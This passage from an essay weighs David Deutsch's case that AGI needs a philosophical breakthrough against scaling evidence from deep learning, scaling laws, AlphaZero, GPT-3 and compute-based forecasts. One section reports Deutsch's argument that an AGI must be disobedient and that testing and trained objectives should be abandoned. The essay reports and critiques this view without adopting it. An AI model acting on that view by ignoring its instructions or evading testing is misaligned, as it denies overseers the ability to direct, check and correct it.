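Deutsch tentatively expects this ability to arrive in a single jump from something much less powerful, which matters for the case for scaling. Charles Babbage's machines illustrate such a jump. His Difference Engine, designed in the 1820s, could only tabulate certain functions, and a bigger one would have tabulated more of them. His later Analytical Engine could choose its next operation according to earlier results, which made it a universal computer. After such a jump, as Deutsch wrote in 1985, "adding additional hardware does not alter the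 machine's set of computable functions", provided that memory is effectively unlimited.

If creativity also arrives in a jump, a chatbot that gets steadily better at imitating people may be no closer to it, and forecasters who extrapolate from test scores would then be measuring the wrong thing. But Deutsch assumes that a change of design causes the jump. An increase in size can cause one too, as in Turing's example of an atomic pile.

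### Guesses and data

Deutsch's favourite example against the idea that knowledge is derived from experience is the calendar. For decades, the year in every date he saw began with 19. He wasn't surprised when that changed to 20, but a thinker who simply expected the future to resemble the past would have been.

Several people in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that this defeats only a crude kind of induction. A program that had seen only the years 1990 to 1999 would predict another year beginning with 19. Given the years from 1900 onwards, it could learn that 0 follows 9 and that the digit to the left then goes up by one, and infer that 2000 would probably come next. Someone more sympathetic to Deutsch answered that extra data alone would not have helped, because a person who checked the calendar every second instead of every day would have seen 86,400 times as many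 19s and been no better able to predict the change.

The objectors' best theory of learning from data was Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. An ideal learner considers every program that reproduces the data so far, gives a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and predicts by weighted vote. Shorter programs, which correspond roughly to simpler theories, get more weight.

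This is surprisingly close to Popper's view. The learner starts with all the programs as guesses and uses the data to reject most of them, rather than deriving the programs from the data. For a similar reason, one commenter called the quarrel between Popper's followers and LessWrong's Bayesians a paper tiger. In practice, no computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, and even an incomplete search is hopeless, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, which is only enough to store 125 characters of text.

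Both sides therefore need a way to come up with good guesses early. When a commenter wrote that creativity is just search, someone replied that one could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The commenter answered that experience with similar problems makes a search more efficient. Training gives a neural network this kind of experience. The two sides disagree about whether this experience can guide a search to an explanation unlike any in the training data. A proof that explanations don't follow from data would not settle the disagreement.

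The blog Conscious Entities found the same gap in Deutsch's position. A follower of Popper still has to pick a few promising hypotheses from an endless supply, and Popper left no procedure for doing so. The blog's author thought that people do it by recognition, and that no algorithm could capture recognition, because applying a rule requires first recognising the things it applies to, and a rule for recognising them would raise the same problem. A reader suggested that the regress could end in something hardwired, and the author agreed that it probably ends in a neural network of some kind. Neural networks have turned out to learn recognition well. The Toronto network won its image-recognition contest in October 2012, the month Aeon published Deutsch's essay.

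### Why a list of outputs is not enough

In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch compares two jobs a customer might give a programmer. The first is to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer can supply a table of every input with its correct output, and any program that reproduces the table will do. The second is to produce a new explanation of dark matter, good enough for a physics journal. If the customer supplies a list of acceptable explanations, the customer has already thought of them, so a program that prints one has not created a new explanation.

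Deutsch puts chess and quiz programs in the same class as the temperature converter. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes, he says that a grandmaster can explain why a knight sacrifice was worthwhile and write an exciting book about it, while the program can prove only that the sacrifice doesn't lead to a forced checkmate. He concludes that AGI cannot come from existing programs "merely by improving their performance at tasks that they currently do perform". This is his most direct denial of the scaling view, and he made it before anybody had trained a large language model. According to Deutsch and Siskin, he later told his Cambridge audience that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI.

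The brain in a vat, a stock example in philosophy, supports Deutsch's point that behaviour does not define a thinker. If surgeons kept a physicist's brain alive but cut every nerve leading in or out, it would produce no behaviour, yet the physicist might still be working on dark matter. Someone who defined thinking as giving the right responses to inputs would have to say that the physicist had stopped thinking when the last nerve was cut.

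The example shows that a thinker need not behave in any particular way. It doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of thought, and people have no other evidence about each other's minds. Defenders of Deutsch can point to a giant lookup table that would give all the right replies without thinking, but no such table would fit in the universe. A program that keeps up a long and varied conversation on a real computer must produce its replies in a far more compact way, and it is reasonable to ask whether doing so involves understanding.

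Deutsch's argument about dark matter also has a gap. Programmers can often write a test for an answer they don't have. For example, a proof checker can verify the first proof of a theorem even if the people who wrote the checker had no idea how to prove it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* proposed something similar for dark matter, in which a computer would generate hypotheses at random, work out their consequences and compare these with the data.

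Deutsch's best reply is that agreement with data doesn't make something a good explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to account for. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld. Other gods with other quarrels would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because the same tilt implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Nobody has written a program that measures how hard an explanation is to vary, and judging this seems to require the ability the programmers are trying to produce.

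The argument is therefore strong for physics and philosophy but weak for mathematics, where a machine can check the result. Even in physics, it shows only that programmers cannot yet automate the judging of guesses. People can judge the guesses a program generates, though this is slow and costs some money.

### Making something without understanding it

Deutsch's conclusion that philosophy must come first also assumes that nobody can build a creative program without understanding creativity. His similar-sounding maxim, that if you can't program something you haven't understood it, does not establish this. It means that anyone who understands a thing can program it, but his argument needs the converse, that anyone who can program a thing understands it.

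Evolution is an obvious counterexample to Deutsch's argument. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* observed that natural selection produced creative people without a theory of creativity and without selecting for the ability to pass the Turing test. Neural networks are also trained without a theory of creativity.

Deutsch could answer that evolution took billions of years and an entire planet, so its success is weak evidence that a laboratory could do the same. He also doubts that computer scientists have properly reproduced evolution. He suspects that when researchers evolve a program that makes a robot walk, most of the knowledge comes from the researchers, who chose the robot's parts and the commands that the program could combine. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave open the possibility that somebody with enough compute or a good enough search might create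 an AGI without understanding it. Deutsch therefore has to argue that this is unlikely rather than impossible.

### Apes, people and 60 megabytes

Deutsch bases his hope that a single idea is missing on the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so whatever gives humans this ability must be encoded in that difference. He infers that the answer "cannot be all that difficult" once people ask the question in the right terms.

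He doesn't say how much information that is, but one can estimate it. In a 2005 paper, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium compared the two genomes and found about 35 million single-letter differences and about 5 million insertions and deletions. The insertions and deletions leave each species with some 40 to 45 million letters that the other lacks. DNA has four letters, so each letter takes 2 bits to record. The positions of the changes must be recorded too. The changed letters are about 86 letters apart on average, and recording the gap from one to the next takes about 8 bits.

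| What has to be recorded | Size |
|---|---|
| 35 million changed letters, at 2 bits | 9 MB |
| Positions of those letters, at about 8 bits | 35 MB |
| 45 million letters found only in humans, at 2 bits | 11 MB |
| Positions of 5 million insertions and deletions, at about 11 bits | 7 MB |
| Total | about 60 MB |

The whole human genome comes to about 775 megabytes on the same basis. More complete ape genomes published in 2025 have long stretches that don't match up with human DNA at all, and including them could add about another 100 megabytes. Most of that DNA is repetitive, though, and the useful total is probably much smaller than 60 megabytes. About half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee's ancestors after the two lines split, and most of the rest probably have no effect. If one human change in ten matters, about 3 megabytes are left, the size of a digital photograph. That would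 hold half a million words of plain text, enough to describe one idea or many.

The larger problem with the argument is that the 3 megabytes work only as an addition to an ape. A commenter on *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* supposes that intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have the first three. Then D alone separates people from chimpanzees, but it is useless to an engineer who doesn't have A, B and C. Nobody in 2012 could build a machine with the general abilities of a chimpanzee, so programmers were missing much more than D.

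The argument also assumes that apes have no creativity at all. Deutsch cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which suggests to him that apes can copy useful behaviour without knowing what it is for. Patel asked him about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping from a worktop onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain an extraordinarily sophisticated program for acting in unfamiliar surroundings, and that any similar cat would do the same. People who tell each other scary stories round a campfire need less sophisticated programming, he said, but they are creating something. If he is wrong and creativity comes in degrees, the extra DNA may only have given people more of the creativity that apes already had.

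Supporters of scaling have a specific version of that reading, based on neuron counts. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, counts the neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009, she and her colleagues found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. She described it as a scaled-up primate brain. The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, compared with her estimates of about 6 to 9 billion for the great apes.

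An instruction to grow more neurons need not take up much DNA. Humans are the only living animals with the gene ARHGAP11B, and its effect on the brain comes largely from a change in a single letter of DNA. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmoset fetuses, whose neocortex grew larger and more folded than usual. On this reading, the difference between the genomes is small because evolution enlarged a design that improves with size. If so, Deutsch's evidence supports scaling as much as it supports a missing idea.

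Size can't be the whole explanation, however. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number, but shows no sign of being able to do physics. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children still grow up to talk, read and reason with about 8 billion working cortical neurons, a number within the range of the great apes. Deutsch can fairly cite these cases in support of his guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind. A defender of scaling can answer that the human design might have needed a large brain to evolve, even if a smaller one can run it. Comparing humans with apes can't settle this disagreement, because evolution changed the brain's size and organisation together.

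### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, answered the essay in October 2012 with "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet", on Ray Kurzweil's website. He agreed with Deutsch that AGI is possible and that nobody was close to building it. But he saw no need for a breakthrough in philosophy, because he thought three ordinary causes explained the lack of progress.

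One was weak hardware, since computers had been far less powerful than brains for nearly the whole history of the field. Another was a lack of funding, because governments and companies paid for programs that did one useful job and spent very little on general intelligence.

Goertzel's third reason, which he gave the most attention, was the difficulty of integration. He thinks a mind consists of many parts, such as memory, perception and reasoning, which evolution has adapted to one another as closely as the organs of a body. AI researchers had built versions of many of these parts, but separate groups had built them on different principles and tuned them for different tasks, so they didn't work well together. Designing the parts to support one another is slow and difficult, and it doesn't yield the quick, clean results that earn researchers grants and publications. Goertzel was working on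 this integration in OpenCog, an open-source project that combined several kinds of learning and reasoning in one system.

He also denied that engineers need a theory of creativity before they start. An engineer might build a creative machine while philosophers were still arguing about creativity, just as a painter can paint beautiful pictures without settling what beauty is.

Deutsch has a good answer to Goertzel's comparison of programmers with painters. A painter steps back, looks at the canvas and changes what is wrong, using a mind that can already create and criticise. Programmers have such minds too, but unlike painters they have to build that ability into what they make. Part of the comparison still holds, because Deutsch supposes that people will know an AGI when they see one. Programmers could therefore, in principle, work as painters do, by trying things and keeping what looks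 right.

His answer on hardware is less convincing. He could say that a slow computer running the right program would still think, only slowly, so weak machines cannot explain the absence of AGI. That would be a fair reply if programmers wrote the whole program by hand. But if the program has to learn most of what it knows, five months of training would take four centuries on a machine a thousand times slower, and nobody would live to see whether the method works.

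Deutsch and Goertzel disagree less about integration than they appear to. If nobody knows how to make the parts of a mind work together, Deutsch can reasonably say that an idea is missing and that Goertzel has identified the gap. Goertzel thinks closing it takes design and patience. Events since then have only partly supported his diagnosis. Hardware and money did bring the rapid progress he would have expected, but most of it came from single large networks that learned many abilities together, and very little came from carefully fitting separate components to one another.

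## 2012–2020: deep learning, scaling laws and Deutsch's objection to trained goals

The Toronto network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was small by later standards. Its makers' paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that it had 60 million parameters and learned to sort pictures into 1,000 classes from 1.3 million examples. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3 per cent of the contest pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The makers got more training out of the same hardware through several technical choices, such as a type of artificial neuron that trains faster and efficient code for graphics cards. Other groups built larger networks of the same general kind, and by 2015 the best of them made fewer errors on the test than a researcher who had practised it.

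Computers next beat top players at Go, a game with far more possible continuations than chess, and one for which nobody had managed to write down good rules for judging who is ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo learned at first from databases of human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned entirely by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee, which showed that a program could master Go without learning from human experience, given enough self-play.

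### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to earn rewards), thought the whole history of AI had followed this pattern. In his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. A research project lasts a few years, so researchers plan as if they will always have about the same amount of compute. With fixed compute, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Later the gains stop and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. By then, others using simpler methods and much more compute have overtaken them.

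Sutton gives four main examples. In chess, most researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive, deep search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more calculation. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or cylinder-like shapes, but have since replaced them with networks that learn nearly everything from examples.

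He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. He also writes that in each field somebody had to find a good way to use the new computation. He does not claim that compute alone is enough, or that the networks of 2019 would grow into an AGI, and he later became a critic of language models. Even his best cases contain built-in knowledge. Vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that all these successes had needed a good deal of human ingenuity.

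The lesson is also limited because answers in all four fields can be marked automatically and with little effort, for example by the result of a game or by a label that a person has already attached to a picture. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a comment on the essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks which problems are enough like these for search and learning to work, and what people should do about the rest. Deutsch's dark-matter problem is an obvious candidate for the second group, because nobody has a list of right answers or a program to mark new ones.

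Sutton and Deutsch both want a program to contain the process of discovery, not the discoveries themselves. Sutton wants programs "that can discover like we can", and he objects to building in human discoveries partly because doing so makes it harder to see how discovering works. Deutsch, writing in the same year, says that adding more predetermined functions to AIs won't make them general. They disagree about how well the process of discovery is understood, since Sutton thinks it consists of search and learning, or has them at its core, while Deutsch thinks nobody knows what it is.

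### The arithmetic of scaling laws

Sutton's evidence was historical. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University measured the trend in language models, which are networks that learn to predict text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, and researchers average this loss, measured in nats, over a long test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

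Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They mostly used the Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. When they chose the size of the network well for each amount of compute C, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.050

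Here C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, which is a fall of about 11 per cent.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Matching probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
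| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 18.7% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability (strictly, a geometric mean of probabilities). Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Supporters of scaling stress that the law held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, though sceptics can point to the exponent as evidence that returns diminish quickly.

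Kaplan and colleagues also found that details of design hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is the best support in the paper for the view that size matters more than cleverness, but it applies only to variations within one design, the Transformer, which somebody had to invent before anyone could scale it. The LSTMs they trained, an older type of network, did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on remembering more.

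The researchers acknowledged that they had no theory of why the loss should follow a power law. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find the equivalent of the molecular theory behind it. Without such a theory, they wrote, it is hard to tell when the scaling laws can be trusted. In Deutsch's terms, a scaling law predicts without explaining, and extending it to larger networks is the kind of reasoning he attacks with his example of years that begin with 19. The extrapolation nevertheless held for OpenAI's next large model, which used far more compute than any in the study and had a loss close to the trend.

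### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to enlarge the network, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a network about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and for two years they trained most of the largest language models on about 300 billion tokens each, whatever the model's size.

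Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks at DeepMind and found the advice wrong. Parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the compute should buy about 3.2 times as much of both. One of their three ways of estimating this was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

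where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third the penalty for limited training. Enlarging N alone shrinks the second term while the third stays put, so past a certain point the extra parameters are a waste of compute.

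They trace Kaplan's result partly to the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments to a network's parameters during training. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their networks, planned for a long run, and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. At those points the learning rate was still high, so the losses were worse than they would have been in a short run with a schedule to match its length. Most of their networks were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best balance seems to shift a little as networks grow.

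Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction by training a network called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Dividing the compute this way raised the score on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects from Gopher's 60.0 per cent to 67.6 per cent.

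The correction also resolved a contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed between their laws. Beyond around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, compute-efficient training would use too little text to reach the loss that their formula predicted. They conjectured that Transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point, having learned everything reliable that text contains. They also estimated that a network needs text in proportion to N^0.74 to avoid merely fitting its examples. Under Hoffmann's rule, N and the amount of text both grow as C^0.5, so the text grows faster than the C^0.37 needed. Developers have since gone far past 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and their models kept improving.

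The exact exponents are less certain than the paper suggests. The third method puts the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a very narrow range for 400 training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate that fit from partly reconstructed data, disputes intervals this narrow. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 treat the laws as useful rules of thumb that describe diminishing returns. *EfficientLLM* (2025) gives "scale model size and data in tandem" as a heuristic, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that doubling the size of a network or of its dataset reduces the loss by only a few per cent.

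### What a lower loss does not guarantee

All these laws predict the average loss over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy or depend on trivial things. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by following a mathematical argument, and a network raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1 to 90 per cent. Its average loss falls by ln 90 / 1,000, or 0.0045 nats. Increasing training compute from 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss by 0.23 nats, about fifty times as much. The network's loss could therefore match the law whether or not the network had learned to follow the argument.

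Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a model's abilities may change greatly even as its loss falls smoothly, just as an economy can grow smoothly while the technologies behind that growth change. They left it to later work to determine whether further improvement on the loss would continue to improve performance on useful tasks.

Chinchilla is a small real example. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied test collection, yet did worse in 4 of 57 exam subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also did worse on 4 of 62 tasks in another collection, including two that involved mathematical induction and logical arguments. Some of this may be chance, since three of the four exam subjects have little more than a hundred questions each. Still, most of the drops Hoffmann and colleagues found were in formal reasoning, which nobody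 could have predicted from the loss.

Even if a forecaster knows that a model's loss will fall by 11 per cent, predicting that the model will be able to do physics requires a further assumption about which abilities appear at which loss. Forecasts based on compute depend on such an assumption. Sceptics also cannot treat the smoothness of the loss curve as a sign that nothing new is happening.

### The scaling hypothesis

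In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of text, mostly from the internet. Yet it could often do a task when given a few examples in its input. It did arithmetic, translated, unscrambled anagrams and answered SAT analogy questions, without being trained specifically for any of these. Many researchers were unimpressed at first. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the usual verdict was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

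Gwern Branwen thought it was the most important result in years. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the idea. The strong form, which he attributes to OpenAI, is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. The weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind, is that each part of a mind needs an algorithm that somebody has to invent, though each can then be scaled up. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis still holds a position close to the weak form.

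Gwern argues for the strong form by following a network through its training. At first it predicts characters at random, which takes 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, learning to spell to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together to below 3. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and from there each improvement is harder to get and saves fewer bits. In his example, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A network that can't tell whether Janelle is "he" or "she" has to guess, which adds 1 bit. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake at once.

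Gwern estimates that people playing the same guessing game reach about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that a network falls short of that score because of everything it still gets wrong about causes, logic, physical objects and people's intentions. A network can do well for a while by memorising. But the internet contains too many different sums to memorise, so with enough data and parameters the most efficient way to predict the answers is to learn arithmetic. He extends this to reasoning in general, and concludes that a network that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand the text.

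Gwern says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits per token and the second is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 (Kaplan's law for a network of its size gives the same number), so the fall was about 25 per cent. If anything, the correction helps his main point, since the new abilities came with a smaller change in loss. It also makes it less wise to guess what the next 25 per cent would bring, and Gwern says he doesn't know and has met nobody who does.

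He also acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which he says had never convinced him before GPT-3. Even if perfect prediction requires understanding, training might not get anywhere near perfect prediction. It might take more text than exists, or networks might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He answers that GPT-3 had begun to learn the harder things at an affordable size, and that the scaling trend had continued. In 2020 that was reasonable evidence that networks would keep gaining abilities, but weak evidence that they would gain all of them.

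Deutsch would ask whether predicting text ever requires a new explanation. A physics textbook already contains Pauli's neutrino, so a network trained on it only has to learn the idea. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a network usually sees each passage once, so it has to predict the first mention of an idea before seeing it, and a network able to think of the neutrino would predict Pauli's own letter slightly better. This is true, but such passages are so rare that they would barely affect the loss. Nobody can tell from the scaling laws whether training could produce an ability from so weak a signal.

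### Deutsch's case against trained goals

Deutsch published "Beyond Reward and Punishment" in 2019, a year before GPT-3, and it contains his most direct attack on the way people now build AI. It starts from his account of how chess engines improved through ever narrower search, which is a sensible way to reach a fixed goal under fixed rules. He argues that an AGI must be able to look for a better goal when it doesn't know the rules in advance, and that the same narrowing makes this impossible for a chess engine.

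Deutsch grants that a person's quest for understanding is a kind of search through a space of ideas too vast to explore exhaustively. But he says the search has no objective set in advance. Objectives are ideas too, and people create, criticise and replace them along the way. A physicist who sets out to measure something more precisely may end up asking whether it exists. No one could have specified at the start how to score that search, because the physicist also had to discover the right way to score it.

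Deutsch therefore argues that an AGI must be disobedient. An old teaching joke describes a computer as a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron, and Deutsch says that AGI researchers need the opposite, a DATA, or Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application. He points out that nobody can test for disobedience, and imagines a school with compulsory lessons in it and an exam at the end of term. A program that disobeys because its trainers reward disobedience is still doing what they want. He concludes that AGI researchers must give up "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it", and that any testing on the way to an AGI may be counterproductive.

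Part of the essay's argument is moral. Deutsch thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments would be poison to a creative program, as it is to a child, and that making an AGI that cannot help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose its own life. Experiments on existing systems don't bear on this argument, because he doesn't think those systems are people.

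### AlphaZero and the narrowing of chess

Chess is a good first test of the argument because DeepMind had developed a new approach to computer chess two years earlier. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single method for learning chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its designers supplied the rules of each game, a way of encoding the board and a general search procedure, but not the opening books or handmade scoring rules that earlier chess programs used.

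AlphaZero's network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result. The search uses both to explore continuations, and comes back with an improved set of probabilities π. The program plays itself this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

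The first term brings the forecast closer to the result. The second brings the network's initial guesses about a position closer to the outcome of the longer search, so the next search starts from better guesses. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. After four hours, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, a champion program built with years of human chess knowledge. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It had also found the dozen most popular human openings by itself.

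Deutsch's claim that narrower search explains every improvement in chess programs is too strong, because Deep Blue owed much of its success to special chips that let it examine more positions. But AlphaZero fits his description better than any earlier program. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and made up for the difference by choosing positions much better. It gained this ability through an enormous amount of computation rather than from its designers, so in chess the scaling that Sutton recommends produced the narrowing that Deutsch describes.

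AlphaZero also counts against Deutsch's suspicion that the knowledge in such programs mostly comes from the people who set them up. As *Learning to Play* notes, no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked in Go, so the designers had very little knowledge to build in. The program's knowledge was new, and by Deutsch's physical definition it was real knowledge, like the contents of a gene. He can fairly say that it was not explanatory, because the network produces only move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result, and people had to work out why its moves were good.

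AlphaZero fully supports Deutsch's point about aims. Every number it learned traces back to z, the game's result, and the formula gives no credit for an interesting or new game. Only the method was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. Removing human knowledge and adding compute made the program much stronger but no more able to choose a different goal.

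### One objective, many abilities

GPT-3 is a harder case for the essay. Its training objective was as fixed and testable as AlphaZero's, and its training used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, which Gwern compares with a not very different estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. Yet GPT-3 could translate, do sums and write a parody, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. The difference lay largely in the data. Every position in self-play poses the same problem, how to win at Go, while predicting the next word of a recipe, a proof or a quarrel poses a different problem each time.

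A narrow training objective need not produce a narrow program. The objective selects among possible programs, but it doesn't have to become the selected program's own goal or limit what that program can consider. Deutsch had assumed that specifying the goal of training rules out most of the ideas a program could consider, and for chess it does. Training on text seems to have closer to the opposite effect, because people write about nearly everything.

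Deutsch makes the same distinction in his own account of human origins. He argues that since people innovated so little in prehistory, their brains must have evolved because it was useful to copy their elders' behaviour faithfully, and copying complicated behaviour requires guessing what it is for. If that is right, selection for imitation produced the only creative thinkers we know of, and their creativity was a side effect. A language model's training also selects for imitating what people do. The resemblance is loose, since a child learns from a tiny fraction of the text a model is trained on, and the copying Deutsch describes depends on an understanding that he would not grant to a network. But he cannot rule out on principle that training for one thing yields another. When he considers evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world, he objects that the experiment would cause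 vast suffering and might produce a static culture, not that it is impossible.

He also says that people's ability to recognise an AGI won't help them to create one. Trainers had already used judgements of this kind. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but had no formula for one. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times in all. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on those predictions. This turned people's ability to recognise a good backflip into a testable objective. The method works when people can tell which of two attempts is closer to the goal. Deutsch doubts that they can do so for thinking, and a fluent imitation of thought may well look closer than a clumsy original attempt.

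By 2020 the evidence had refuted the essay's suggestion that training to a fixed objective must yield a program with one fixed ability, but not its claim about aims. GPT-3 did whatever its input led it to do, and nobody had seen it choose a problem, find the problem badly posed and replace it with a better one. Gwern argues that a network trained on human writing learns to imitate agents, and that a sufficiently accurate imitation of an agent is an agent. On this view, a network could imitate somebody who changes his mind about what he wants. Deutsch can reply that the person who wrote the prompt had already decided what the network should imitate.

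Disobedience doesn't help to settle this, because a program that ignores its instructions at random is easy to write and isn't creative, while a creative program might still follow its instructions. Deutsch accepts that the quality cannot be examined, so no result could count for or against a system having it. Evidence could bear only on the part of his demand about revising aims, where an observer can at least look at whether a system's new problems turn out to be worth solving.

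## 2018–2023: forecasts from compute, forecasts from insights

Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger network will predict text, but not how large a network has to be to do a person's work. A forecaster who wants a date for AGI needs another way to estimate that size, and Ajeya Cotra based her estimate on the human brain. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report. When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

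Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra based her forecast on the compute needed for training. She also treated better algorithms as extra compute, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast in the same tradition.

She forecast a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies were running. A machine that did nearly all cognitive work would surely qualify, whether or not it created explanations in Deutsch's sense.

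### From the brain to a date

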